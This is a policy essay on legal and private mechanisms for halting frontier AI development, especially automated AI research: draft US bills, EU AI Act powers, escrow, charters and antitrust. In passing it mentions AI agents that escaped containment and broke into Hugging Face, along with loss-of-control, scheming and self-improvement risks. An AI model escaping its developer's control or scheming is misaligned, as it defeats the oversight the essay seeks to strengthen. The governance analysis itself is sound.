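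Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects to the government's method even if the decision was right. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the government was caught by surprise and fell back on legally questionable powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. Anthropic made a similar complaint at the time, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026).

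### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months later, Politico published a draft of such a statute, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how a halt would come about:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines a developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
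2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it must tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department decides whether to seek a halt. If it does, it must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
4. The department takes that case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
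5. The judge may then suspend the model. The draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from doing so.

A risk qualifies only if it is foreseeable and imminent and exceeds California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Automated AI research is not on that list. Hashim credits the draft with ways of handling the risks of such research, but as reported, the power to halt depends on the three listed dangers. The department could presumably argue that automated research was about to cause one of them, but it would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent. That is difficult when the fear is that each generation of models will make the next one harder to control.

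Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June proposal on which the company based the bill, comes closer on this point. It lists automated research as a fourth risk when that research could accelerate or amplify the other three. An agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in any of the four categories, even if the danger was not imminent. But the remedies it suggests are fines, a ban on deploying further models and limits on models already deployed. These would not clearly stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor.

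The October draft adds a remedy that the June framework lacks. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said a court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. But the draft does not cover the risk from automated research, which the June framework includes. Combining the two would produce something close to a halt authority for automated research.

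Critics mostly attacked the burden of proof. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reads the draft as requiring the department to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He also objects that it requires the judge to weigh the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of letting it run. Mowshowitz collects these and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without first persuading a judge.

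Cimino replied that a power to halt models is substantial and needs a meaningful standard, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the intended procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. The comparison gives his argument little support because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

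Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale. The power could still apply, since the test concerns risk rather than harm already done. But an evaluator who had watched agents break into Hugging Face would have had to predict that a far worse incident would happen soon.

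Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also said the company would explore policies for letting the government adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry. Such a policy could address research automation directly, because it would regulate speed and could apply before an attack or escape was imminent.

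### Other American proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government itself to test AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and would face steep daily fines if they tried.

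The tests would look for loss of control, use of models as weapons by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", among other dangers. The reported risks do not include research automation. Developers also seem to be required only to take part in the tests before releasing a model, with no reported rule that a bad result blocks release. The department would gain unusually good evidence about what a model can do, but Congress would still have to decide what should happen when a model could replace the people who built it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators want a vote and wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

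Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline on 7 October under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before releasing a model. According to MeriTalk, the standards would cover risks including loss of human control and agents escaping from secure test environments.

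Cantwell's outline does mention research automation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes "unsafe recursive self-improvement" in the incidents that developers would have to report promptly. A report is useful, but it would arrive after the event. The audit that might stop a company applies before release, so a developer could keep a self-improving model for its own research and never need to pass it. The developer making the report would also be the first to decide which self-improvement counts as "unsafe".

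Another Senate draft, from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, appears even narrower. Cruz described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. It would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

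This bill is the clearest attempt to make research automation a reason to stop, and it covers development as well as release. Crowell & Moring report that its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research. Today's models already do that to some degree, so the law or the agency would have to set a threshold for how much acceleration is too much. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and that bill will need a similar threshold.

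OpenAI's policy blueprint proposes making a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main body for measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the blueprint's obligations read as a list but are really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A halt order also depends on an earlier step, since an agency that cannot yet measure automation has little basis for issuing one.

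Without waiting for Congress, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to young users. They also asked the courts to restrict its development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The courts have not ruled on the allegations. Even if the states win, they may struggle to justify limits on AI research in a case about chatbots and children.

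### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has some power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models), the Commission can require mitigations. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

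If a provider in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them binding by formal decision. If the Commission did this with a pause pledge, the company could no longer amend it by posting a new version on its website. The company must choose to offer the pledge, but fear of a harsher measure gives it a reason to.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) details what developers of the most capable models should do. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless its safety is similar to that of a model already assessed or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

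The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It treats research automation as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk, rather than as a fifth risk on this list, and counts AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems among the possible causes of losing control. The Commission could therefore build a case on research automation without waiting for an attack, though it would still have to connect the automation to a systemic risk. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they are the first to judge whether the Code's promise not to proceed applies.

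The Commission's clearest power to stop a model applies to the European market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before the provider places it on that market. A company could also respond to an order by withdrawing the model from Europe and continuing to use it for research in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus between American state laws and international approaches on publishing safety frameworks, but there is no consensus yet on who may stop a model.

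| Instrument | Who could impose a stop | Is research automation enough by itself? | What the stop could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | The Commerce Department | It was not the concern | Foreign nationals' access to two models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Apparently not | Development, release and internal use |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The government, if a developer avoids testing | No | Release |
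| Cantwell's framework | No official named in the reported outline | No, but developers must report "unsafe" cases | Release |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Only if it creates a systemic risk | Mainly release in Europe |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A new federal agency | Probably, depending on the definition | Development and release |

### Political misuse and neglect

A government that can halt a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, or threaten to. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and designated it a supply chain risk, though a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March, Axios reported. The export order followed in June. Bullock, who wants stronger regulation, concedes that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest to abuse, and that someone who takes safety seriously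 might weaken them if they distrusted the executive branch.

But the June order needed no new statute. If Congress passes nothing, officials keep their improvised powers and companies get no protection from them. Under the sensible limits in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard and would face fast judicial review. A numerical trigger for research automation would fit these limits well because it leaves officials less room to single out a company.

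Officials may also refuse to use the power. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge can act only if the Commerce Department asks. Bullock notes that Lutnick, who runs the department, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. This may be the bigger weakness for a pause pledge, because a halt would then depend on an official who may be as reluctant as the developer. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the department to go to court within a fixed time of a verifier's finding, or by letting another party go to court if the department did not.

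### Mistaken halts

Officials could also stop a model that is safe. The government explained so little in public that it is hard to tell whether they did so in June. The Cato Institute objected on free speech grounds that the administration had in effect forced major models to shut down without public explanation. A statute could require written reasons, and Anthropic's draft would at least make the department argue its case before a judge.

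Judicial review takes time, however, and waiting for it could do more lasting harm than a mistaken halt. A company can switch a model back on, as Anthropic did on 1 July, but it may be impossible to regain control of a model that has escaped. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. One option in Anthropic's June framework comes close to this by letting an agency impose a provisional remedy in an emergency, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

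That compromise seems especially suitable for research automation, where the evidence will probably be uncertain when a decision is most urgent. A provisional halt of, say, 30 days would limit the harm from a mistake while investigators examined the company's records, though its value would depend on whether they could learn enough in that time.

### Competitors abroad

An American order to halt would not bind laboratories in China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump claimed in a post that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

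Supporters have partial answers. A market rule like the EU's applies to foreign developers that want to sell there. The Sanders-Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, and Cantwell proposes a secure channel to China for AI emergencies. None of these would stop a foreign laboratory from automating its own research in secret.

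Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone therefore also applies to countries. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of their nearest foreign rival. If a law halts them all for three months, they are still six months ahead. If it halts them for two years, the rival has the capability to itself for fifteen months. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one country but weak against a short one. A rival that steals the leading model's weights wipes out much of the lead whether or not anyone pauses, so better security would allow a longer halt.

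## The case for contracts, escrow and other private precommitments

A company can bind itself to a pause without waiting for Congress. It can sign a contract, put money in escrow or change its charter, and courts already enforce many arrangements like these. Each is a precommitment device, which penalizes breaking a promise later or makes it impossible.

The main advantage of a contract is speed, since two willing parties could sign one within weeks, while the bills in Congress could take years and might never pass. A contract can also cover promises that the state laws miss. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. This document omits the Preparedness Framework's duty to stop development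 at the Critical level. If only this document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California cannot use the adherence duty to enforce the halt, but the other party to a contract containing the same promise could still sue.

### Hostages in exchange

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson explained how businesses make promises believable by handing over "hostages", valuable things they lose if they break their word.

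A supplier may be able to make a customer's parts cheaply by buying machinery that suits nobody else. But if the customer cancels, the machinery is nearly worthless, so the supplier may stick with general-purpose machines and charge more. The customer can solve this by handing over a deposit that it loses if it cancels. The supplier can then safely buy the machinery, and the customer gets cheaper parts.

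A developer could gain from a deposit in the same way. In the earlier numerical example, a firm with a binding pledge did better on average than a firm with none, because outsiders reward a promise they can believe. A company that means to pause also expects to get its deposit back, so a refusal to risk any money gives outsiders some reason for doubt. (The company might just fear losing the money through somebody else's mistake.)

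Williamson also considered which hostages are safe to give. He suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Similarly, money forfeited under a pause pledge would be better paid to an unconnected charity than to a rival or whoever judges the breach, since either of those would profit if a breach were found.

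The comparison with trade fails in an important way, because outsiders may never learn that a developer's research has passed the trigger for a pause, whereas a supplier knows at once when a customer cancels an order.

### How large the forfeit must be

With an escrow, a neutral party holds the company's money and releases it only on agreed conditions. With a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay if the company breaks its pledge, then recovers the money from the company. For example, a company could pledge to pause training if AI doubles its research speed, and lose its deposit if it passes that point and keeps training.

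Suppose also that the company would gain $3 billion by continuing. There is a 60% chance that the breach comes to light and a 50% chance that someone can then prove it, so the company has a 30% (0.6 × 0.5) chance of losing its deposit. With a $10 billion deposit, the expected loss is $3 billion, which only cancels out the gain, so the deposit must be larger than $10 billion to deter the breach.

Keeping so much money in escrow is expensive. If the deposit earns 5% a year and the company could earn 15% by using the money, each $10 billion deposited costs it $1 billion a year.

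| Chance of finding and proving a breach | Deposit must exceed | Yearly cost of that deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 60% | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 90% | $3.3 billion | $330 million |

Better evidence is therefore valuable to a company that sincerely wants to bind itself. If good records and outside access raised the chance of proof from 30% to 90%, the company would save about $670 million a year, probably far more than the records and access would cost.

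The gain from continuing is the hardest figure to estimate, and $3 billion may be much too low. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially to list their shares at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If faster research raised the value of a $1 trillion company by just 5%, the gain would be $50 billion. With a 30% chance of proving a breach, the deposit would then have to exceed $167 billion, which is more cash than any developer is likely to lock up.

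A company could put newly issued shares in escrow instead. It would not have to set aside cash, and the penalty would grow with the company's value. A breach would dilute the existing owners, so they would have a reason to stop managers from breaking the pledge. But shares worth 10% of the company would fall short of the deposit in this example.

Another approach is to shrink the gain. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI firms commit in advance to donating much of any extremely large profits they make from fundamental breakthroughs. If such a clause took half of the $50 billion gain, the deposit could also be half as large. The clause would have the most effect when the gain is enormous, which is also when a cash deposit becomes impractical.

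Firms might even want to make binding commitments. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled a race between developers who could promise to share their profits. Firms benefited from joining the agreement in a wide range of scenarios, and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wished to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. This is encouraging, but the firms were simulated and were not promising to pause. Profits are far easier to measure than research automation, and a firm that owes a donation can still race ahead.

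### Penalties, standing and amendment

American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty clause, a term that makes one party pay far more for a breach than the other could reasonably expect to lose. A deposit large enough to deter a breach may well look like a penalty. If a breach would cost a customer $50 million and the contract paid the customer $10 billion, the payment would be 200 times the loss.

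The company would have some grounds for defending the figure. California's Civil Code makes the party challenging such a clause prove that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. Courts also allow more latitude when a loss is hard to estimate, as the harm from runaway AI research is. But most of that harm would fall on people outside the contract, and a judge might not count it. English law may be more favorable. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that such a payment is enforceable unless it is out of all proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A safety charity could argue that it has such an interest in a pause, though the argument would be new.

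Lawyers could also avoid the language of damages by writing a contract that lets the company choose between pausing and paying $10 billion to continue. Courts enforce prices more readily than penalties, although they consider how a clause works as well as what it is called. This version would also let the company buy its way out of the pledge. Alternatively, the company could give the money to an independent trust at the start, and the trust could return it in instalments while the company complied. The most useful remedy would be a court order to stop training, but judges have discretion over whether to grant one.

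Somebody must also be able to sue if the company breaks its pledge. A promise on a website, with nothing given in return, usually isn't a contract. The parties to a contract can enforce it, and so can outsiders they intended to benefit, but members of the public who would merely be safer if the company paused usually cannot. A company serious about its pledge would therefore name a claimant with the money and motivation to bring a difficult case, such as a well-funded charity.

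The parties to a contract can also change it whenever they all agree. This is a milder form of the loophole in the state laws, because the company needs one other signature to change "doubles" to "quadruples". A customer who wants the next model might gladly sign. Several independent counterparties would be harder to persuade, particularly if the contract required all of them to consent and delayed any weakening by six months.

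### Holding chips or weights instead of money

Losing a deposit punishes a company after it has broken its pledge. An outside party that controlled part of the company's computing power could stop the training. A developer that rents chips could agree that its cloud provider will suspend training when a named assessor gives notice. A developer that owns its chips could give some of the access keys to a neutral custodian.

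This would be hard to apply to research automation. An AI system doing research runs on the same kinds of chips as one answering customers, so the provider would need to know what each job was for. The developer could also rent chips elsewhere. A cloud provider would be reluctant to suspend a large customer because it would lose revenue, especially if it had invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI.

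Escrow of model weights has a precedent in software, where a custodian may hold a supplier's source code and release it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. Releasing a dangerous model's weights as a punishment would spread the danger, so a custodian could instead hold one of the two keys needed to unlock the stored weights and refuse to use it once the model had passed the trigger. That might work for a finished model in storage, but it would do little about a model that researchers already use every day, because the working copies must be unlocked.

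### OpenAI's charter and its promises to two states

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a clever answer to the problem of pausing alone, because a company that joins the leader does not simply fall behind.

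OpenAI's charter promise to step aside for a rival project is weak as a binding promise, because OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to success, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". The company's current intentions are also unclear. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project, and its new principles omitted the promise. But Not For Private Gain found that the charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the clause intact.

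The charter gained some legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The original nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for several undertakings from OpenAI. One is to publish the charter as the principles the new company will use to carry out its mission. An attorney general could perhaps argue that OpenAI must therefore honour the clause on assisting a rival, but the clause is vague, so the argument would be hard to win.

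The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) is more interesting as a model for a future pause pledge because it addresses two problems with ordinary contracts. The attorney general is a party, so a public official can enforce it in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar conditions and explains that, under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

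Under these undertakings, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can overrule management by requiring the company to reduce risks or by halting the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum doesn't amount to a pause at automated research, however. It contains no trigger tied to research and no forfeit, and the halt it describes concerns releases. The committee also has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which might extend to training or internal use. But that right comes from a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not published its wording or explained which decisions it covers.

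Some of the protections are also easier to change than the termination clause suggests. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not require the attorney general to approve these changes. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, and its board can give them up.

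Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had met no resistance. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to tell whether those delays were expensive.

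The committee still has little independence. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

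The two attorneys general could extract these promises because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure. A state has no comparable leverage over a company that started as a business.

### Trustees, shareholders and customers

Anthropic said in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, would gain the right to elect a majority of its board. The trustees could then replace directors who ignored a pause pledge. But Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Its current safety policy requires the board only to consult the Trust before amending a pledge. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement considerably by requiring the Trust's consent before the board weakens the conditions that trigger a pause.

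Shareholders have a narrower role. Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose boards decide how to weigh the public interest against profit, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains. Delaware lets shareholders sue over that balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, once it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. A stock market listing would therefore let many more shareholders sue, but judges would still defer heavily to an informed board without conflicts of interest. Shareholders would have a stronger claim if the charter explicitly stated the duty to pause.

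A large customer could put a pause pledge in its purchase contract, with a right to cancel and get a refund if the developer broke the pledge. The customer would have standing to sue and could show a loss. But it would usually want faster progress, so it might prefer to waive the clause.

The closest real example is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on a level of AI capability, though it did not require a pause. Microsoft was to have exclusive access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and an expert panel confirmed this, according to Investor.bg's Bulgarian news report *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI*. The trigger would have let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to its later technology. The companies removed the trigger in April 2026 after months of tense negotiations.

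This is evidence both for and against such contracts. Two highly sophisticated companies were willing to let outside experts confirm that a capability trigger had been met, even with a great deal of money at stake. But they also found the trigger troublesome enough to remove, which required only each other's agreement.

### A contract that waits for rivals

All these devices bind one company at a time, so they don't address Karnofsky's objection to pausing unilaterally. A conditional contract would address it more directly. Each developer would promise to pause at the trigger, but the promise would take effect only once enough other developers had signed.

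In the earlier numerical example, bad publicity alone was enough to make a firm keep its pledge if its rivals paused too. A conditional contract could get the firms to pause together, because a firm that signs early has no obligation to pause until the others sign.

It is hard to choose how many developers must sign before the contract takes effect. If it needs only four of five serious developers, each would prefer to stay out and carry on while the other four pause. If it needs all five, any one of them can block it. The companies might do better to name the developers that must sign, starting with the two or three closest to the trigger.

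Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a related scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and notifies the others, who also pause similar work until suitable safety measures are in place. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to run this, including public pressure, a formal agreement among developers, a single auditor serving all of them, and a legal requirement. The scheme could use research automation as the trigger instead of a failed capability test, but each company would have to disclose its progress to the others, and would probably agree to do so only through an outsider.

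### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

An agreement to pause together may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction, like an agreement among carmakers to make fewer cars. A "naked" restraint, which has no purpose except to limit output, would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would probably not save it. If the restraint was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

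The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how an agreement is worded. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research plan is much safer legally, but it is hardly a pledge to pause. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

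Antitrust specialists disagree about how a court would decide. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose, according to Clubic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition. He thinks the law would protect such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, meaning one that supports a legitimate joint project.

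Consumers have already brought a test case. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement and seeking triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. It cites Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied in a post that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

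The case is continuing. In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, but the ruling was procedural (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). If the companies had signed a conditional pause contract, the plaintiffs would not need to infer an agreement from public statements.

The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A single developer's escrow should therefore be fairly safe from a similar lawsuit. If five developers made separate escrow agreements with the same charity, each conditional on the others, a court might well treat them as one agreement among rivals.

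Congress could remove the obstacle with an exemption. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026). A narrower exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only pauses at a published trigger, after an outsider confirmed that the trigger had been met. But companies would still have to wait for Congress to act, a delay that private contracts were supposed to avoid.

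### Who decides when the money is lost

Escrow agents hold the money and follow instructions. They do not investigate AI laboratories, so the contract must specify who decides whether a laboratory has kept its pledge. Every other private precommitment also leaves that question open unless its terms name someone to decide it.

| Device | Who could enforce it | Who would decide that the trigger was met |
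|---|---|---|
| Escrow or bond | The other party, or an intended beneficiary | An assessor, arbitrator or court |
| Custody of chips or weights | The custodian or cloud provider | An assessor who notifies the custodian |
| OpenAI's undertakings | The attorneys general | OpenAI's boards and safety committee first, since there is no research trigger; a court in a dispute |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, through the board | Anthropic, under its current policy |
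| Customer contract | The customer | A panel or court; otherwise the developer |
| Contract among developers | The other developers | A shared auditor or arbitrator |

A company could choose that person or panel now, without a new law. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside assessors in its pilot. Their announced work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but a contract could also require an assessor to decide whether a research trigger has been met. An arbitrator could then hear any challenge within days.

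The contract should also say what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the escrow example, someone had to prove a breach before the company lost its deposit. Suppose instead that the company gets its deposit back only if the assessor certifies that it stayed below the trigger or paused. If the assessor wrongly certifies one in five companies that breach, a company that keeps training past the trigger has an 80% chance of losing its deposit, up from 30%.

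The assessor will sometimes refuse an honest company too. If it does so 5% of the time, breaking the pledge raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 75 percentage points. To outweigh a $3 billion gain, the deposit must then exceed $4 billion, which is still much less than $10 billion. An honest company would face an expected loss of about $200 million from the assessor's mistakes. Whether any company would accept that depends largely on how accurately an assessor can measure research automation.

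## Can an outsider tell when AI research has been automated?

A well-placed outsider can reach an informed opinion about how far a company has automated its research, but probably not one firm enough to justify seizing a $10 billion deposit. The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic with access to extensive private data and published two reports on 5 November 2026.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly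 uncertain about how to combine it.

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is credible, because details of how one company automates its research would help rivals automate theirs. But the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

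The effect of a finding of "plausible" would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the assessor had to prove that the company had crossed the threshold, the company would carry on. Under Anthropic's older policy, which put the burden on the company, the same finding might have triggered the consequences.

### Share of code and share of research

The share of code that AI writes is probably the easiest measure to collect. At Anthropic it is about 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company can shift this number without changing its research, for instance by letting AI write long programs where short ones would do.

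A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that research is going much faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose coding takes 40% of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the team works about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the team would work about 1.7 times as fast.

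Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is meant to cover research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises, but AI does most of the work.

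In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. These figures could support the claim that AI has automated none of Anthropic's research, about a quarter of it, or nearly all of it. A pause trigger based on the index would therefore have to specify which level counts as automated.

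Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic manipulated the result, and a company selling AI might like a high number. But if a high number could force the company to pause, it would have a reason to prefer records and ratings that produced a low one.

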